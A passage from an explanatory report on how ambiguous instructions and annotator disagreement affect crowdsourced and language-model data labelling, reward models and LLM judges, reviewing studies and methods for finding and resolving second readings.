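If people contradict themselves on 18 percent of repeated comments, the slip rate p is 10 percent. If 40 percent of workers call a comment toxic, some of them slipped, and so did some of those who called it fine. The estimated share who really think it toxic is (0.40 − 0.10) / (1 − 2 × 0.10), or 37.5 percent. If only 8 percent had called it toxic, the method would count all of those answers as slips. When a dataset has no repeated questions, the researchers estimate p from patterns in the answers, which is less reliable.

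Gordon and colleagues applied this to a well-known set of comments from Jigsaw, on which models had a reported ROC AUC of 0.95. ROC AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random toxic comment above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A hypothetical model that always gives the majority label would score only 0.73 when compared with people's stable opinions.

The 0.73 is a ceiling, the best score any model could get if it has to give everyone the same answer. The paper's abstract describes the change as a correction from 0.95 to 0.73, which makes 0.73 sound like the new score of a real model. The museum batch has a ceiling too. Any label a model gives a statue can match at most 60 percent of the workers' answers for it, so the model can match at most 84 percent of all their answers. The researchers found that the adjustment made little difference for ordinary object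 recognition.

The method removes random slips, but it can't separate disagreement over what "toxic" means from disagreement over values. It also treats a worker's consistent misapplication of the instructions as a stable opinion. Results also depend on whose answers count. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Lam and colleagues (2022) let people who run online services choose whose judgements a toxicity model should represent. These people chose more diverse juries, which changed 14 percent of the model's decisions without any change to the task description.

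Later studies show that the correction is hard to get right. *NUTMEG* (2025) describes a method for separating lasting disagreement from careless answers. In tests where the true rate of disagreement was known, the method worked well overall, but it overestimated very low rates and underestimated very high ones. Schouten and colleagues (2026) studied Reddit comments and found that some disagreements only follow from an earlier one. If two people disagree about whom a comment attacks, they will probably also disagree about what it says about that target. Counting each differing label separately would therefore make one alternative reading look like several.

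None of these toxicity studies tested what happens when requesters refuse to pay for minority answers.

### Preferences between chatbot answers

Developers often train a chatbot by showing people two answers to the same request and asking which is better. The lawyer comparing two answers about a lease would be doing this work. Developers use the choices to train a reward model, which predicts how much people will like an answer, and then train the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

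For *Diverging Preferences* (2024), Zhang, Wang and colleagues obtained the individual votes behind two datasets in which people compared pairs of answers. People clearly disagreed about which answer was better on 39 percent of the pairs in MultiPref and 24 percent of those in HelpSteer2. The public version of HelpSteer2 left out the pairs with high disagreement, so developers who trained on it could not see that people were divided about them.

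The researchers read samples of the contested pairs to find out why they were contested. An underspecified request was a factor in 20 percent of the contested MultiPref pairs and 22 percent of those in HelpSteer2. For example, one user typed "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (PostgreSQL is a database program), and both answers played along sensibly. In one, the chatbot introduced itself as a server, and the other displayed the prompt where a user would type a command.

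In these cases the ambiguous text is the user's request, which is part of the item, not the requester's instructions to workers. Such pairs make up only about 8 percent of all pairs in MultiPref and 5 percent in HelpSteer2. Length was a more common factor, in 38 and 44 percent of the contested pairs, respectively. People's tastes may have differed, or the instructions may not have said whether "better" includes "shorter", and the categories don't distinguish the two. Errors in the chatbot's answers, which some people missed or minded less, were a factor in 14 and 24 percent of the contested pairs. A pair could have several causes, and when three of the researchers classified the same pairs independently, their kappa was only about 0.6.

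A common type of reward model gives each answer a score and calculates the probability that a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2 as

1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

where r₁ and r₂ are the two scores. Suppose that 60 percent of people prefer the longer answer whenever two answers differ only in length. A reward model that fits every vote will learn a gap of ln(0.60/0.40), or 0.41, in favour of length. If the developer takes a majority vote of five people first, the longer answer wins 68 percent of the time, as reading A did with the statues. The gap becomes ln(0.683/0.317), or 0.77. The chatbot then gets nearly twice the advantage for pleasing the same 60 percent of people.

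In the experiments, reward models favoured one answer about as strongly when people were divided as when they agreed. Training on every vote instead of the majority didn't solve this, so aggregation can't be the only cause. The researchers also tested whether the gap between a model's scores for two answers could identify the pairs people disagreed on. For models trained in the standard way, the ROC AUC was between 0.44 and 0.49, slightly worse than guessing. Reward models that predicted a range of opinions did better, at 0.58 to 0.65.

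A chatbot trained on these rewards would probably learn to favor the majority's taste, though Zhang and colleagues measured the reward models without training chatbots on them. They also didn't separate out the effect of who was recruited. They found that people disagree and that reward models don't reflect the disagreement, but they didn't show that anyone lost money for preferring the less popular answer.

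A scoring rubric (a list of criteria for graders) could settle whether a shorter answer is better, but it can also make one reading of the user's request the only correct one. If the rubric for the database request requires a command prompt, a chatbot that first asks what the user wants will fail. Something similar happened on WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests on which a language model does the scoring. The researchers found that eight of the 50 requests that seemed most likely to divide people were underspecified. In six of these eight, one chatbot had asked for clarification, and it lost five times. Six cases are too few to estimate how much this affects a chatbot's total score.

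In *From Noise to Nuance*, Wan, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared 101 papers on subjective labelling with the methods of qualitative research. They argue that labelling projects still often treat disagreement as noise, and recommend asking workers to explain their choices, including when they compare chatbot answers. An explanation could show whether someone preferred the shorter answer because of taste or because of how they understood "better".

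### What a reader of the paper can check

Checking whether a dataset has discarded a reading requires the instructions, the workers' separate answers and the rules for removing workers. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) checked how often researchers provide such details. They used a language model to extract information about 2,667 labelling tasks from 1,603 papers on language technology published between 2018 and 2025.

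Only 34 percent of the tasks came with guidelines complete enough for someone else to repeat the work. This share rose from 20 percent in 2018–2021 to 40 percent in 2022–2025. Papers described some kind of filtering of answers or workers for 25 percent of tasks. They reported no measure of agreement for about 60 percent, although that includes tasks where only one person labelled each item, so agreement could not be measured.

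For 76 percent of tasks, the papers described no method for resolving disagreements. When they described one, the most common was a majority vote. The papers reported keeping the full spread of answers for only 14 of the 2,667 tasks.

These figures are approximate. When two people independently judged whether a paper's guidelines were complete enough, they agreed 66 percent of the time, with an alpha of 0.33. The researchers found the papers by searching for terms such as "human evaluation", which may favour authors who write more about their labelling. Researchers may also have used filtering without mentioning it in their papers.

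Reporting was worse when people judged AI output than when they built a dataset, so a reader who sees that people preferred one chatbot to another is less likely to learn who those people were or how the researchers checked their work. The number of these evaluation tasks in the sample rose from 380 in the earlier period to 1,043 in the later one.

Kunilovskaya and colleagues found no information about pay for 44 percent of tasks. For the rest, they recorded only whether people were paid and whether the paper gave a rate. Their categories don't cover rejected work, so a paper's reporting could count as complete even if it omitted how many answers the requester had refused to pay for.

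## When language models do the labelling or the judging

A requester can also send the items to a language model instead of hiring workers. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) reviewed 93 papers on using models to label text for social science. Of these, 85 recommended it for at least some tasks, but 48 of those 85 did not deal with checking whether the labels were valid.

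Suppose the requester sends a model the museum batch with the question "Does this picture contain a person?" If the model counts the first statue as a person, it will probably count the other 39 too, because it gets the same prompt each time. These labels would be more consistent than the ones from the majority vote, which split the statues 27 to 13. That would help a requester who wanted reading A, but one who wanted B would get 40 wrong labels with no inconsistency to reveal the problem. With human workers, the requester could have found the B readers by comparing pairs of workers, whereas running the same model twice mostly shows whether it gives the same answers again.

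Haldar and Hockenmaier found in *Rating Roulette* that models grading text often gave the same text different scores on different runs. A model may therefore also mix readings of a task.

Adding a second model may not reveal the other reading either. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 choose labels for quotations from community discussions, and compared them with the labels chosen by a majority of five workers. They used the F1 score, which is 1 when two sets of labels match and falls when either set contains labels that the other lacks. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the workers and Llama 0.44, but the two models scored 0.62 against each other. The models may have shared a reading that most workers didn't have. However, the workers' labels were noisy, which would also have lowered both models' scores against them.

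### A definition with a gap in it

When social scientists hire experts to label news reports of protests, the experts ask questions during trial rounds, such as whether a labour strike counts. In *What is a protest anyway?*, Halterman and Keith (2026) argue that researchers used to have to write a full definition to answer these questions. A model given only the word "protest" can produce plausible labels without raising such questions, which they call "silent failure".

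Halterman and Keith compare four sets of instructions that researchers have used for labelling protests. If angry young people smash shop windows, the event counts as a protest under one set, which includes riots, but not under a second, which excludes violence by the participants. A hunger strike by one person counts under a third set but not under the second. They don't consider any of these definitions more accurate than the others, because each suits a different purpose.

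Crowd workers are more like models than experts are, because they also choose a reading without asking. A worker earning two cents has little reason to write to the requester about an ambiguous item such as a statue. But workers don't all choose the same reading, so the requester can look for disagreement among them.

Halterman and Keith support the claim about silent failure with examples from published research whose prompts gave label names but few or no definitions. They didn't measure how often a model would point out the missing definitions if it had the chance. Chatbots sometimes ask what a user means, as in the WildBench examples, but a prompt that demands only "yes" or "no" prevents this.

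They also ask whether statistics can repair the damage afterwards. Researchers can correct for a model's mistakes by having experts label a random sample of the same items. To estimate the share of pictures with people in them, for example, they count each "yes" as 1 and each "no" as 0, and calculate:

corrected share = model's share − average of (model's label − expert's label)

If the model follows A on the museum batch, it gives an estimate of 70 percent. If the experts follow B, the average difference between its labels and theirs in a representative sample is 40 percentage points, and the corrected estimate is 30 percent, the right share for the braking system. But if the experts got the same short question and also follow A, the difference is zero and the estimate stays at 70 percent.

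Halterman and Keith simulated a similar problem in which a researcher wants to know how peaceful protests affect an election. In the simulation, peaceful protests raise the vote against the government and violent events lower it. Each of the 250 runs used generated data instead of real text, with 10,000 labels from a simulated model and 1,000 from simulated experts. The experts followed their instructions perfectly, while the model made random errors at rates of up to 20 percent.

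When the definition excluded violence, the corrected estimates centred on the true effect, and reducing the model's errors made them more precise. The estimates remained biased when the definition didn't mention violence, even as the model's error rate approached zero, because a more accurate model was still applying an incomplete definition.

The simulation shows that this can happen, but the size of the bias depends on the researchers' choices. Violent events make up 5 percent of the simulated documents and peaceful protests about 14 percent, so roughly a quarter of the "protests" under the incomplete definition are violent. That definition also counts every violent event, although only about 15 percent of them meet the other criteria for a protest. The omission might cause less bias in real news reports.

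Putting a full definition in the prompt may not be enough either. Halterman and Keith cite evidence that it doesn't always override the meaning a model learned in training, and that models can have trouble with very long instructions.

### Choosing a judge when several ratings are defensible

Developers also use language models as judges, which grade the answers of other models. To choose a judge, they usually have people rate a sample of answers, combine the ratings into one label per answer, and see which model matches those labels best. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when more than one rating is reasonable.

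Most rating tasks use forced choice, where the rater must pick a single option. The alternative is to ask for a response set, meaning every option the rater considers reasonable. For example, if every rater in the sample thinks a blunt joke could reasonably be labelled toxic or not toxic, each response set would contain both labels, but forced choice would record only one per rater.

| Rater | Response set | Forced choice |
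|---|---|---|
| People | "Toxic" and "not toxic" | "Not toxic" |
| Judge 1 | "Toxic" and "not toxic" | "Toxic" |
| Judge 2 | "Not toxic" | "Not toxic" |

Judge 2 matches the human raters when they must pick a single answer, while Judge 1 matches them when they can select every answer they consider reasonable. A company that wants to block anything people could reasonably consider toxic needs Judge 1, but the usual test, which compares single answers, would lead it to choose Judge 2.

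The developer can't work out the response sets from the forced choices alone. Suppose 20 percent of people choose "toxic" and 80 percent choose "not toxic". The share who find "toxic" reasonable is 20 percent if none of the second group would also accept it, but 44 percent (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.30) if 30 percent of them would.

Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial models on 11 rating tasks. They measured performance by how well a model would block unwanted answers or estimate how common a property was. Judges chosen by forced-choice agreement performed up to 31 percent worse than judges chosen with response sets. In an example from an earlier version of the paper, about whether summaries were fluent, one standard agreement measure ranked GPT-3.5 Turbo above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo would have added 28 percentage points to the error in the estimated share of fluent summaries.

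The 31 percent is a worst case and rests partly on assumptions about people. The researchers had people's forced choices but not their response sets, so they calculated what those sets would be if people accepted a second answer at various rates. They took the range of rates from the models' own answers. When the assumed rate was below about 20 to 30 percent, a forced-choice measure that kept the full spread of votes did nearly as well as response sets.

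A developer can collect real response sets fairly cheaply. In the experiments, 100 ratings in both forms were almost as good as complete response sets. The researchers also suggest adding a clearly defined "maybe" where possible. The definition is important. Cropland Capture had a "maybe" button, but many volunteers still seem to have answered "no" for pictures of clouds.

### Disagreement that remains after clarification

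People may still disagree after a requester has tried hard to remove ambiguity. For *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?*, Ke, Wang and colleagues (2026) built seven datasets of 1,500 items each, including medical texts, billing records and product pictures. Ten professional labellers first tried about 50 items from each dataset and reported what confused them. The researchers answered their questions and revised the guidelines. Five of the ten then labelled each item independently.

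Fleiss' kappa ranged from 0.39 to 0.84 across the six datasets where the researchers could calculate it. It was above 0.8 for two tasks, sorting billing records and sorting product pictures, and below 0.6 for the other four. The lowest score was for a medical privacy task with two possible labels, where about 6 percent of answers matched nobody else's. This means the five people labelling each item split four to one on roughly 31 percent of the items.

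Ke and colleagues say clarifying the guidelines ensures the remaining disagreement reflects real difficulty, not different readings of the rules. They don't test this by asking the labellers for their reasons. A trial of 50 items can also miss a rare problem. In the first photograph job, where 300 of the 100,000 pictures showed statues, a random sample of 50 would include a statue only about 14 percent of the time.

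The researchers then had models label the same items, and counted a model's answer as correct if at least two of the five people had given it. This rule accepts some minority readings. In the museum batch, a model following A would be marked correct on 91 percent of the statues and one following B on 66 percent, compared with 68 and 32 percent under a majority vote.

A model with a plain prompt scored 60 percent on average, and the researchers' system scored 75 percent. That system has three copies of a model label each item and a fourth choose among the labels, and it rewrites the copies' prompts based on earlier errors. People scored 89 percent, but their test was easier because a person's answer needed to match only one of the other four people's answers.

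The gap looks much smaller when measured by consistency. Adding the system to the five people as a sixth labeller lowered the average score only from 0.64 to 0.62 (the average includes an F1 score for the seventh dataset). But a similar kappa is weak evidence that a model labels like a person. Ten of the 15 pairs among six labellers are still pairs of people, so even a poor model can't lower the score very far. On the product pictures, the model with a plain prompt was right only 40 percent of the time, and adding it lowered kappa only from 0.81 to 0.76.

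### People who check a model's labels

A requester might have the model suggest labels and pay people to correct them. Schroeder and colleagues tested this with 410 people recruited through Prolific. The main experiment used 200 quotations from discussions about health and vaccines in New York. Five people labelled each quotation, choosing from a list of 20 labels, either on their own or after seeing a model's suggestions.

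When people worked alone, their majority labels included 40 percent of the labels GPT-4 had chosen. When they saw GPT-4's suggestions, their majority labels included 81 to 87 percent, depending on how the suggestions appeared on screen. Telling people that the suggestions came from AI didn't prevent the increase. The suggestions didn't save time, although people who saw them had an extra question to answer.

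Evaluating a model against labels from people who have seen its suggestions can make it look much better than it is. GPT-4's F1 score was 0.47 against labels from people who had worked alone and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. The suggestions can also change what researchers conclude from the data. The label for people who based their vaccine decisions on data was applied to four quotations without suggestions and to 19 with them.

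Some of the added labels may have been right. With 20 labels to choose from, a person without suggestions can easily miss one that clearly applies, so the suggestions may have been useful reminders. The experiment had no independent answer key, so its results can't distinguish useful reminders from suggestions that people simply accepted. The models are also old now, and a stronger one might make better suggestions. But those could still all follow one reading, and people may be even more likely to accept them.

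The usual checks would not have detected the change. People failed the test questions about equally often with and without suggestions, and their agreement went up. All five people agreed with GPT-4 on 8 percent of its labels when they worked alone, and on up to 38 percent when they saw the suggestions. If the requester also paid for matching answers, workers would have another reason to accept a suggestion, because they would expect everyone else to have seen it.

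### Workers who use models themselves

Workers may also consult a model without telling the requester. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same five-minute survey about drones on Prolific and Mechanical Turk in the summer of 2025. They recorded copying and pasting, and asked people at the end whether they had used AI. By these signs, 8 percent of the 50 participants on Prolific had probably used a model to write answers, compared with 84 percent of the 49 on Mechanical Turk. All participants on both platforms had approval rates above 98 percent, so the common practice of filtering by approval rate did not keep suspected AI users out.

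The researchers could not confirm who had used a model. The figures are also for written answers, and the researchers don't know whether the same people used models for the multiple-choice questions, which are more like labelling. Copying a question about a statue into a chatbot takes longer than clicking "yes", so the rate for simple labels may be much lower.

If workers did use models for labelling, five answers could contain fewer than five independent judgements. Suppose 40 percent of the museum workers ask a model that follows A, and the rest answer for themselves. The share of "yes" answers for statues rises from 60 to 76 percent, so workers agree more often even though nobody has clarified the task. The majority vote then follows A on 91 percent of the statues instead of 68.

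Requesters who try to catch workers who use models may punish the wrong people. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, of whom 100 had collected written answers through crowdsourcing. Of those 100, 44 said they had seen workers use models, and 17 of the 44 had rejected submissions because of it. The signs they relied on most were a writing style that seemed typical of AI and unusually fast work. But in Xu and Malkin's survey, suspected users had a longer median time, about ten minutes compared with six for everyone else. That difference may be due to chance, but it doesn't support treating fast work as a sign of AI use.

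Asking people not to use AI may work better on some platforms. When Xu and Malkin made this request on Prolific, they detected no AI use among 50 participants. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk seemed to reduce the use of models, but 29 percent of participants then gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question.

### Using models to find second readings

Models can also help a requester find an ambiguity before paying anyone. The requester could ask a model to list the ways someone might understand "Does this picture contain a person?", then write a separate labelling prompt for each. If statues count as people under one prompt but not under another, the two sets of labels for the museum batch should differ only on the 40 statues. The requester could then look at those pictures and decide on a rule.

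Some evidence supports parts of this method. Halterman and Keith say that models could help researchers find unusual cases while writing definitions, but that testing this would require expert labels for several versions of a definition. They also leave open whether such help would make researchers too confident that a definition was complete. *Through the Judge's Eyes* (2025) describes one kind of test, in which four models rate the same items before and after researchers refine the instructions. The researchers compare the models' ratings with each other and with people's. The comparison with people is important because new wording could make the models agree on a reading that people don't share.

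Disagreement between models may also point to items that divide people. In *JudgeProfile* (2026), seven people rated 23 pairs of chatbot answers. Models had disagreed about which answer was better in 21 of those pairs. People's agreement on a pair ranged from 40 to 100 percent, so some pairs divided people too. The study had only two other pairs for comparison, so it can't show that models' disagreements are a good way to find such items.

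None of these studies tested whether different prompts reproduce the readings that real groups of workers have. A requester who uses prompts to look for those readings should run each prompt several times, because some differences will be random variation of the kind Haldar and Hockenmaier found. The results also won't show how common each reading is, so a requester who finds a broad and a narrow meaning of "person" would still have to ask people which one they use.

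## Rewriting the task so that one reading remains

A requester who discovers that a task has two readings can often remove one by adding a sentence to the description. Whether that improves the data depends on what the requester wants to know. The team with the braking system wants every worker to apply the same rule about statues. A museum planning a search page might want to know how many visitors would expect the bronze general to appear when they search for "person", and a rule about statues would prevent it from finding out.

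Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, call the braking team's kind of task prescriptive and the museum's descriptive. In a prescriptive task, workers apply one belief the requester has written down, so disagreement means that somebody misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines have a gap. In a descriptive task, workers give their own beliefs, and their disagreement may be the main finding. Requesters who never choose between the two tend to get labels that neither record the range of opinion nor follow a single rule, like the mixed labels the majority vote gave the statues.

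In an experiment by Röttger and colleagues, 60 people labelled the same 200 tweets as hateful or not. Twenty answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?", and on average two people agreed on 74 percent of the tweets (a kappa of 0.20). Another 20 used detailed guidelines to answer whether each tweet met the criteria for hate speech, and they agreed on 94 percent (0.78). The last 20 answered the same question about criteria with only a short definition. They agreed on 73 percent (0.15), and the tweets they disagreed on did not differ systematically from those the first group disagreed on.

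People with only a short definition seem to have mostly fallen back on their own views, even though the question sounded as if it had a right answer. A requester who refused to pay for minority answers in that group would be penalising people for their opinions. The experiment measured only agreement, so it doesn't show how often people with the detailed guidelines applied them correctly.

Descriptive tasks have a drawback too, because a requester may need dozens or hundreds of people per item to find out what a population thinks. Röttger and colleagues mention a study by Sap and others that asked 641 people about the toxicity of only 15 examples.

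### Paying workers to find borderline items

In a prescriptive task, the requester has to find the other possible readings before ruling them out. *In Search of Ambiguity* (Pradhan, Schaekermann and Lease, 2021) presents a method called Find-Resolve-Label, in which workers look for borderline items before the labelling starts.

In the "find" stage, workers see the draft question, such as "Is there a dog in this image?", and one picture for which the answer is unclear. They search the web for other pictures that would be hard to label and give each a short tag such as "toy dog". In the "resolve" stage, the requester marks some of these pictures as "yes" or "no", and the software adds them to the instructions as examples. In the "label" stage, workers label the real items using the new instructions. If a sample of their labels is still poor, the requester can collect more examples and try again.

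Workers found readings that the researchers hadn't thought of. One sent a picture of a Chihuahua tagged "toy dog", which is how the researchers learned that the term also means a small breed. Another sent a photograph of a man. It looked like spam until the researchers recognised him as the reality television star Dog the Bounty Hunter, and a requester in a hurry would probably have rejected it. The researchers' own instructions could also be read in two ways. In early trials, some workers sent pictures that were ambiguous in general, rather than ones that made the question about dogs hard to answer.

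To test the examples, Pradhan and colleagues wrote three questions and gave each two intended meanings, one meant to be more intuitive than the other. They used the same 40 pictures throughout, and nine workers labelled each picture under each set of instructions. The table shows how often the labels matched the intended meaning.

| Question | What counts as "yes" | No examples | Random examples | Borderline examples, pictures only | Borderline examples, tags only | Borderline examples, both |
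|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a dog? | Dogs of any size | 76% | 83% | 88% | 91% | 91% |
| Is there a dog? | Dogs, wolves and foxes | 70% | 66% | 90% | 91% | 87% |
| Is there a fake dog? | Wolves, foxes and similar animals | 48% | 59% | 69% | 79% | 82% |
| Is there a fake dog? | Cartoons, toys, robots, statues and objects | 79% | 86% | 86% | 87% | 86% |
| Is there a toy dog? | Small breeds | 69% | 79% | 89% | 91% | 88% |
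| Is there a toy dog? | Stuffed toys and robots | 93% | 96% | 94% | 97% | 97% |

Average accuracy across the six tasks was 72 percent with no examples, 78 percent with random examples and 89 percent with the tags of borderline examples. Examples helped least when workers already shared the requester's meaning, as with stuffed toys, and most when "fake dogs" meant wolves and foxes. The paper first calls that meaning the more intuitive of the pair but later lists it among the less intuitive ones. The workers' answers fit the later description, so even researchers who study ambiguity can find it hard to predict which reading others will find natural.

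The results for individual kinds of picture include a case much like the bronze general. In a task where dogs, wolves and foxes counted as "yes", the correct answer for a statue of a dog was "no". Without examples, workers gave that answer only 19 percent of the time, so most of them had a broad reading like A in the museum batch. With tags, the figure rose to 89 percent. Workers also generalized from the examples. After learning that robot dogs didn't count, they labelled all the stuffed toys correctly, up from 22 percent, so a requester may not need to list every exception.

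Hiring more workers would not have had the same effect. With random examples, the majority vote of nine workers was wrong on more than half of the ambiguous pictures in two of the six tasks.

The gains would be smaller in most real jobs. The researchers filled the test set with borderline pictures, some from the find stage, and acted as the requester themselves. In the first photograph job, where statues were rare, better examples would hardly change the overall accuracy, though they could still matter a lot to the team with the braking system.

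### Letting workers ask

Workers can also point out unclear instructions while they work. For *WingIt* (Manam and Quinn, 2018), the researchers wrote 34 web-search tasks and planted 65 ambiguities in them. One task was to find the release date of "the Harry Potter movie", without specifying which one. Workers could post a question with their best guess at the answer, or edit the instructions. Some waited up to three minutes for the requester to confirm or correct the guess, while others carried on as if it were right.

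Workers who waited for a reply gave correct results 63 to 64 percent of the time. Those who relied on their guesses were right 40 to 41 percent of the time, about the same as workers who couldn't ask anything (39 percent). Manam and Quinn report that workers noticed most of the ambiguities but often couldn't tell which meaning the requester wanted. When the task was to find the price of an iPhone, for example, workers in the United States answered in dollars and workers in India answered in rupees. Each unconfirmed guess also became part of the instructions for later workers, who could then repeat the mistake if it was wrong.

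The improvement therefore came from the requester's reply, which raised the median time per task only from 136 seconds to 173. But the requesters were the researchers, who had planted the ambiguities and already knew the answers. The braking team might have to meet to decide whether a cyclist pushing a bicycle is a pedestrian. Even with quick replies, more than a third of the results were wrong.

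Manam and Quinn also paid a bonus of 10 cents for a guess that matched the requester's meaning and 5 cents for a relevant guess that didn't, and they promised to approve the work of anyone who followed their own best guess. A worker who reads the task as B and asks about the bronze general therefore earns something even if the requester prefers A. The experiment had no group without this promise, so it doesn't show whether workers asked more questions because of it.

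### Trying the task out first

A simpler method is to run the task on a few items and ask workers what confused them. Gaikwad, Chhibber and colleagues (2017), in *Prototype Tasks*, propose doing this with three to seven workers before every launch. They tested this with seven experienced requesters, who each designed three tasks: classifying websites by their stance on legalising marijuana, copying the text that answered a search query, and summarising a video. The requesters revised their tasks after reading the feedback. New workers then did either the original or the revised version, and the requesters compared the results without knowing which version had produced them.

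Seven people judged work on their own tasks, preferring the results from the revised tasks 51 times and those from the originals 31 times. The difference is statistically significant if the 82 comparisons are independent, but with so few judges they may not be. About 49 percent of the feedback was about the interface, such as links that workers couldn't click, so some of the improvement may have had nothing to do with second readings.

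A trial on a few items can also miss the rare borderline ones. *Sprout* (Bragg, Mausam and Weld, 2018) describes a tool for finding difficult items. Workers label a sample using the draft instructions, and the software selects items on which they disagreed. Other workers decide whether each of these is ambiguous. They write a rule to settle each ambiguous item and turn the others into test questions with explanations. The software groups the suggested rules and shows the requester the biggest groups first. The requester decides how to treat the ambiguous cases, edits the instructions and chooses test questions, which the software turns into a tutorial and an entry test.

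Because the software looks mainly for disagreement, it could miss a reading that all the workers share but the requester doesn't. The find stage of Find-Resolve-Label might catch it, since only one worker has to think of the problem.

Bragg and colleagues tested Sprout on 11 university students, eight of whom had posted crowdsourcing tasks before. Each student wrote instructions for two jobs, labelling pictures of cars and labelling websites about travel. They used Sprout for one job and a comparison tool for the other, in which they sorted the items themselves without workers' feedback. Most of them preferred Sprout, but about half said they would use both tools in future. One wanted to start with the comparison tool so that the workers' ideas wouldn't bias her own idea of the task.

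Two experts, who didn't know which tool the students had used, then rated the instructions from 1 to 5 by how many kinds of ambiguous item they covered. Both experts rated the Sprout instructions for the cars 1.2 points higher on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance with so few participants (p = 0.11). There was no difference for the travel websites. The researchers couldn't measure whether workers labelled more accurately, because each student had decided independently what counted as a car and there was no shared answer key.

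Researchers rarely report using trial runs to revise a task's instructions. *The State of Pilot Study Reporting in Crowdsourcing* (2023) found only 14 papers, 8 percent of those it reviewed, that described doing so. Other papers often mentioned improving the task over several rounds but gave no details.

### Better instructions or more checking

The best evidence on whether to invest in instructions or in checking comes from *Labeling instructions matter in biomedical image analysis* (Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues, 2022), in which 864 workers outlined the surgical instruments in frames from keyhole operations. Of these, 708 were on Mechanical Turk and the rest worked for four labelling companies. Each worker got a short text, a longer text with more detail and counterexamples, or the longer text with pictures that included rare cases.

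The longer text made no significant difference. With pictures, the odds of a severe error (an outline that missed the instrument completely) were 0.37 times those with the short text, which would lower an error rate of 20 percent to about 8 percent. Most of the improvement came on difficult frames, where the light was poor or instruments crossed.

It is less clear that the pictures themselves made the difference. The illustrated instructions were 961 words long, compared with 446 for the longer text and 168 for the short one, so workers also got more information. In the experiment with dogs, borderline pictures alone worked worse than tags alone on all six tasks, perhaps because a single picture doesn't always make the general rule obvious.

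The follow-up, *Quality Assured* (Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues, 2024), measured how much checking improved the outlines. At the four companies, 34 experienced checkers reviewed the outlines and corrected any they thought were wrong. The researchers measured each outline's overlap with the correct one using the Dice score, which is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas. When workers and checkers had either of the longer sets of instructions, checking raised the median score by less than 2 percent at two companies and not at all at the other two. Checking didn't help substantially with the short instructions either. Unchecked outlines from workers with the illustrated instructions were far better than checked outlines from workers with poorer instructions.

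The checkers had the same instructions as the workers, so where these didn't make clear what to outline, the checkers had to guess too. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers declined to answer the companies' questions about the content of the instructions. Checkers on an ordinary project could ask the client, and might then be more useful. Checking did help with some difficult images, such as those with underexposed or overlapping instruments. Many of the errors that better instructions prevented probably came from workers overlooking instruments rather than reading the task differently.

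Rädsch and colleagues recommend that requesters improve the instructions before paying for checking. They couldn't publish the companies' prices, so their paper doesn't show how much improvement each option buys per dollar. But a requester writes a rule once, while a checker looks at every item. Three people could spend a working week discussing the rule for statues and still use fewer hours of work than checking the 100,000 photographs once.

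### When detailed rules lower agreement

More detailed instructions don't always make workers agree. In *Disambiguating sentiment annotation* (Äyräväinen, Hinds and colleagues, 2025), 106 people on Prolific labelled 252 sentences as positive, negative, mixed or neutral. Other crowd workers had written the sentences to cover nine kinds of ambiguity, and the researchers published them as the AmbiSent dataset. Half the labellers got minimal instructions with two examples, and the other half got a definition of sentiment, three examples of every label, and rules for each kind of ambiguity.

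Agreement was lower with the detailed rules than without them (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.50 compared with 0.59), although the researchers had expected the rules to increase it. People with the detailed rules were also no more consistent with themselves, giving the same label to 77 percent of repeated sentences a week later, compared with 80 percent in the other group. But their majority votes matched the intended labels on 86 percent of sentences, compared with 79 percent for the other group.

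Sentences with two targets help explain this. Under the detailed rules, "I liked the food, but the waiter was rude" is mixed, but changing "rude" to "very rude" makes the sentence negative because the negative feeling is then stronger. People with minimal instructions agreed fairly well on such sentences (an alpha above 0.60), but their majority vote was right only half the time. A group would get the same score if it called every sentence with two opposing feelings "mixed" and got only the mixed and neutral ones right. People with the detailed rules had to judge which feeling was stronger. Their alpha fell to just below 0.40, but their majority vote was right 64 percent of the time. A requester who chose the instructions with the higher agreement would have got less accurate labels.

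Some people also ignored the rules or relied on intuition when the rules seemed inconclusive. One remembered that the instructions called "England lost to France" negative, but considered such sentences statements of fact and labelled them neutral. In the group with detailed rules, 36 percent said the instructions went against their intuition.

The accuracy comparison somewhat favours the group given detailed rules, because the intended labels followed the same principles as those rules. The difference was also much smaller for individual workers, who were right 70 percent of the time with detailed rules and 67 percent without.

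The guidelines for hate speech had the opposite effect on agreement, possibly because the two sets of rules required workers to do different things. "Statues do not count as people" settles a whole category of pictures, and a worker only has to recognise a statue. "Choose the stronger feeling" replaces one judgement with another on which people can also differ. A requester who wants agreement should probably prefer rules about categories where the purpose allows it. However, the two experiments differed in many other ways, including the number of labels and how Äyräväinen and colleagues chose the sentences.

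### The limits of a written rule

Every added rule makes the instructions longer, which may deter workers. Wu and Quinn (2017), in *Confusing the Crowd*, wrote eight versions of a single Mechanical Turk task. The version that explained what the requester would accept or reject had 199 words, while the others averaged about 91. Among workers who viewed it, the share who took it was 45 percentage points lower than for a plain version that followed none of the usual advice. Wu and Quinn suspect the length put workers off, though the list of reasons for rejection may also have frightened them. In their sample of 135 real tasks, 77 percent of requesters had not explained at all what they would accept or reject.

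Workers have a good financial reason to skip long instructions. A worker who labels ten photographs in 50 seconds at two cents each earns $14.40 an hour. If the worker first spends four unpaid minutes reading 961 words of instructions, the rate falls to about $2.50 an hour. A requester who wants people to read the instructions should pay for the reading time.

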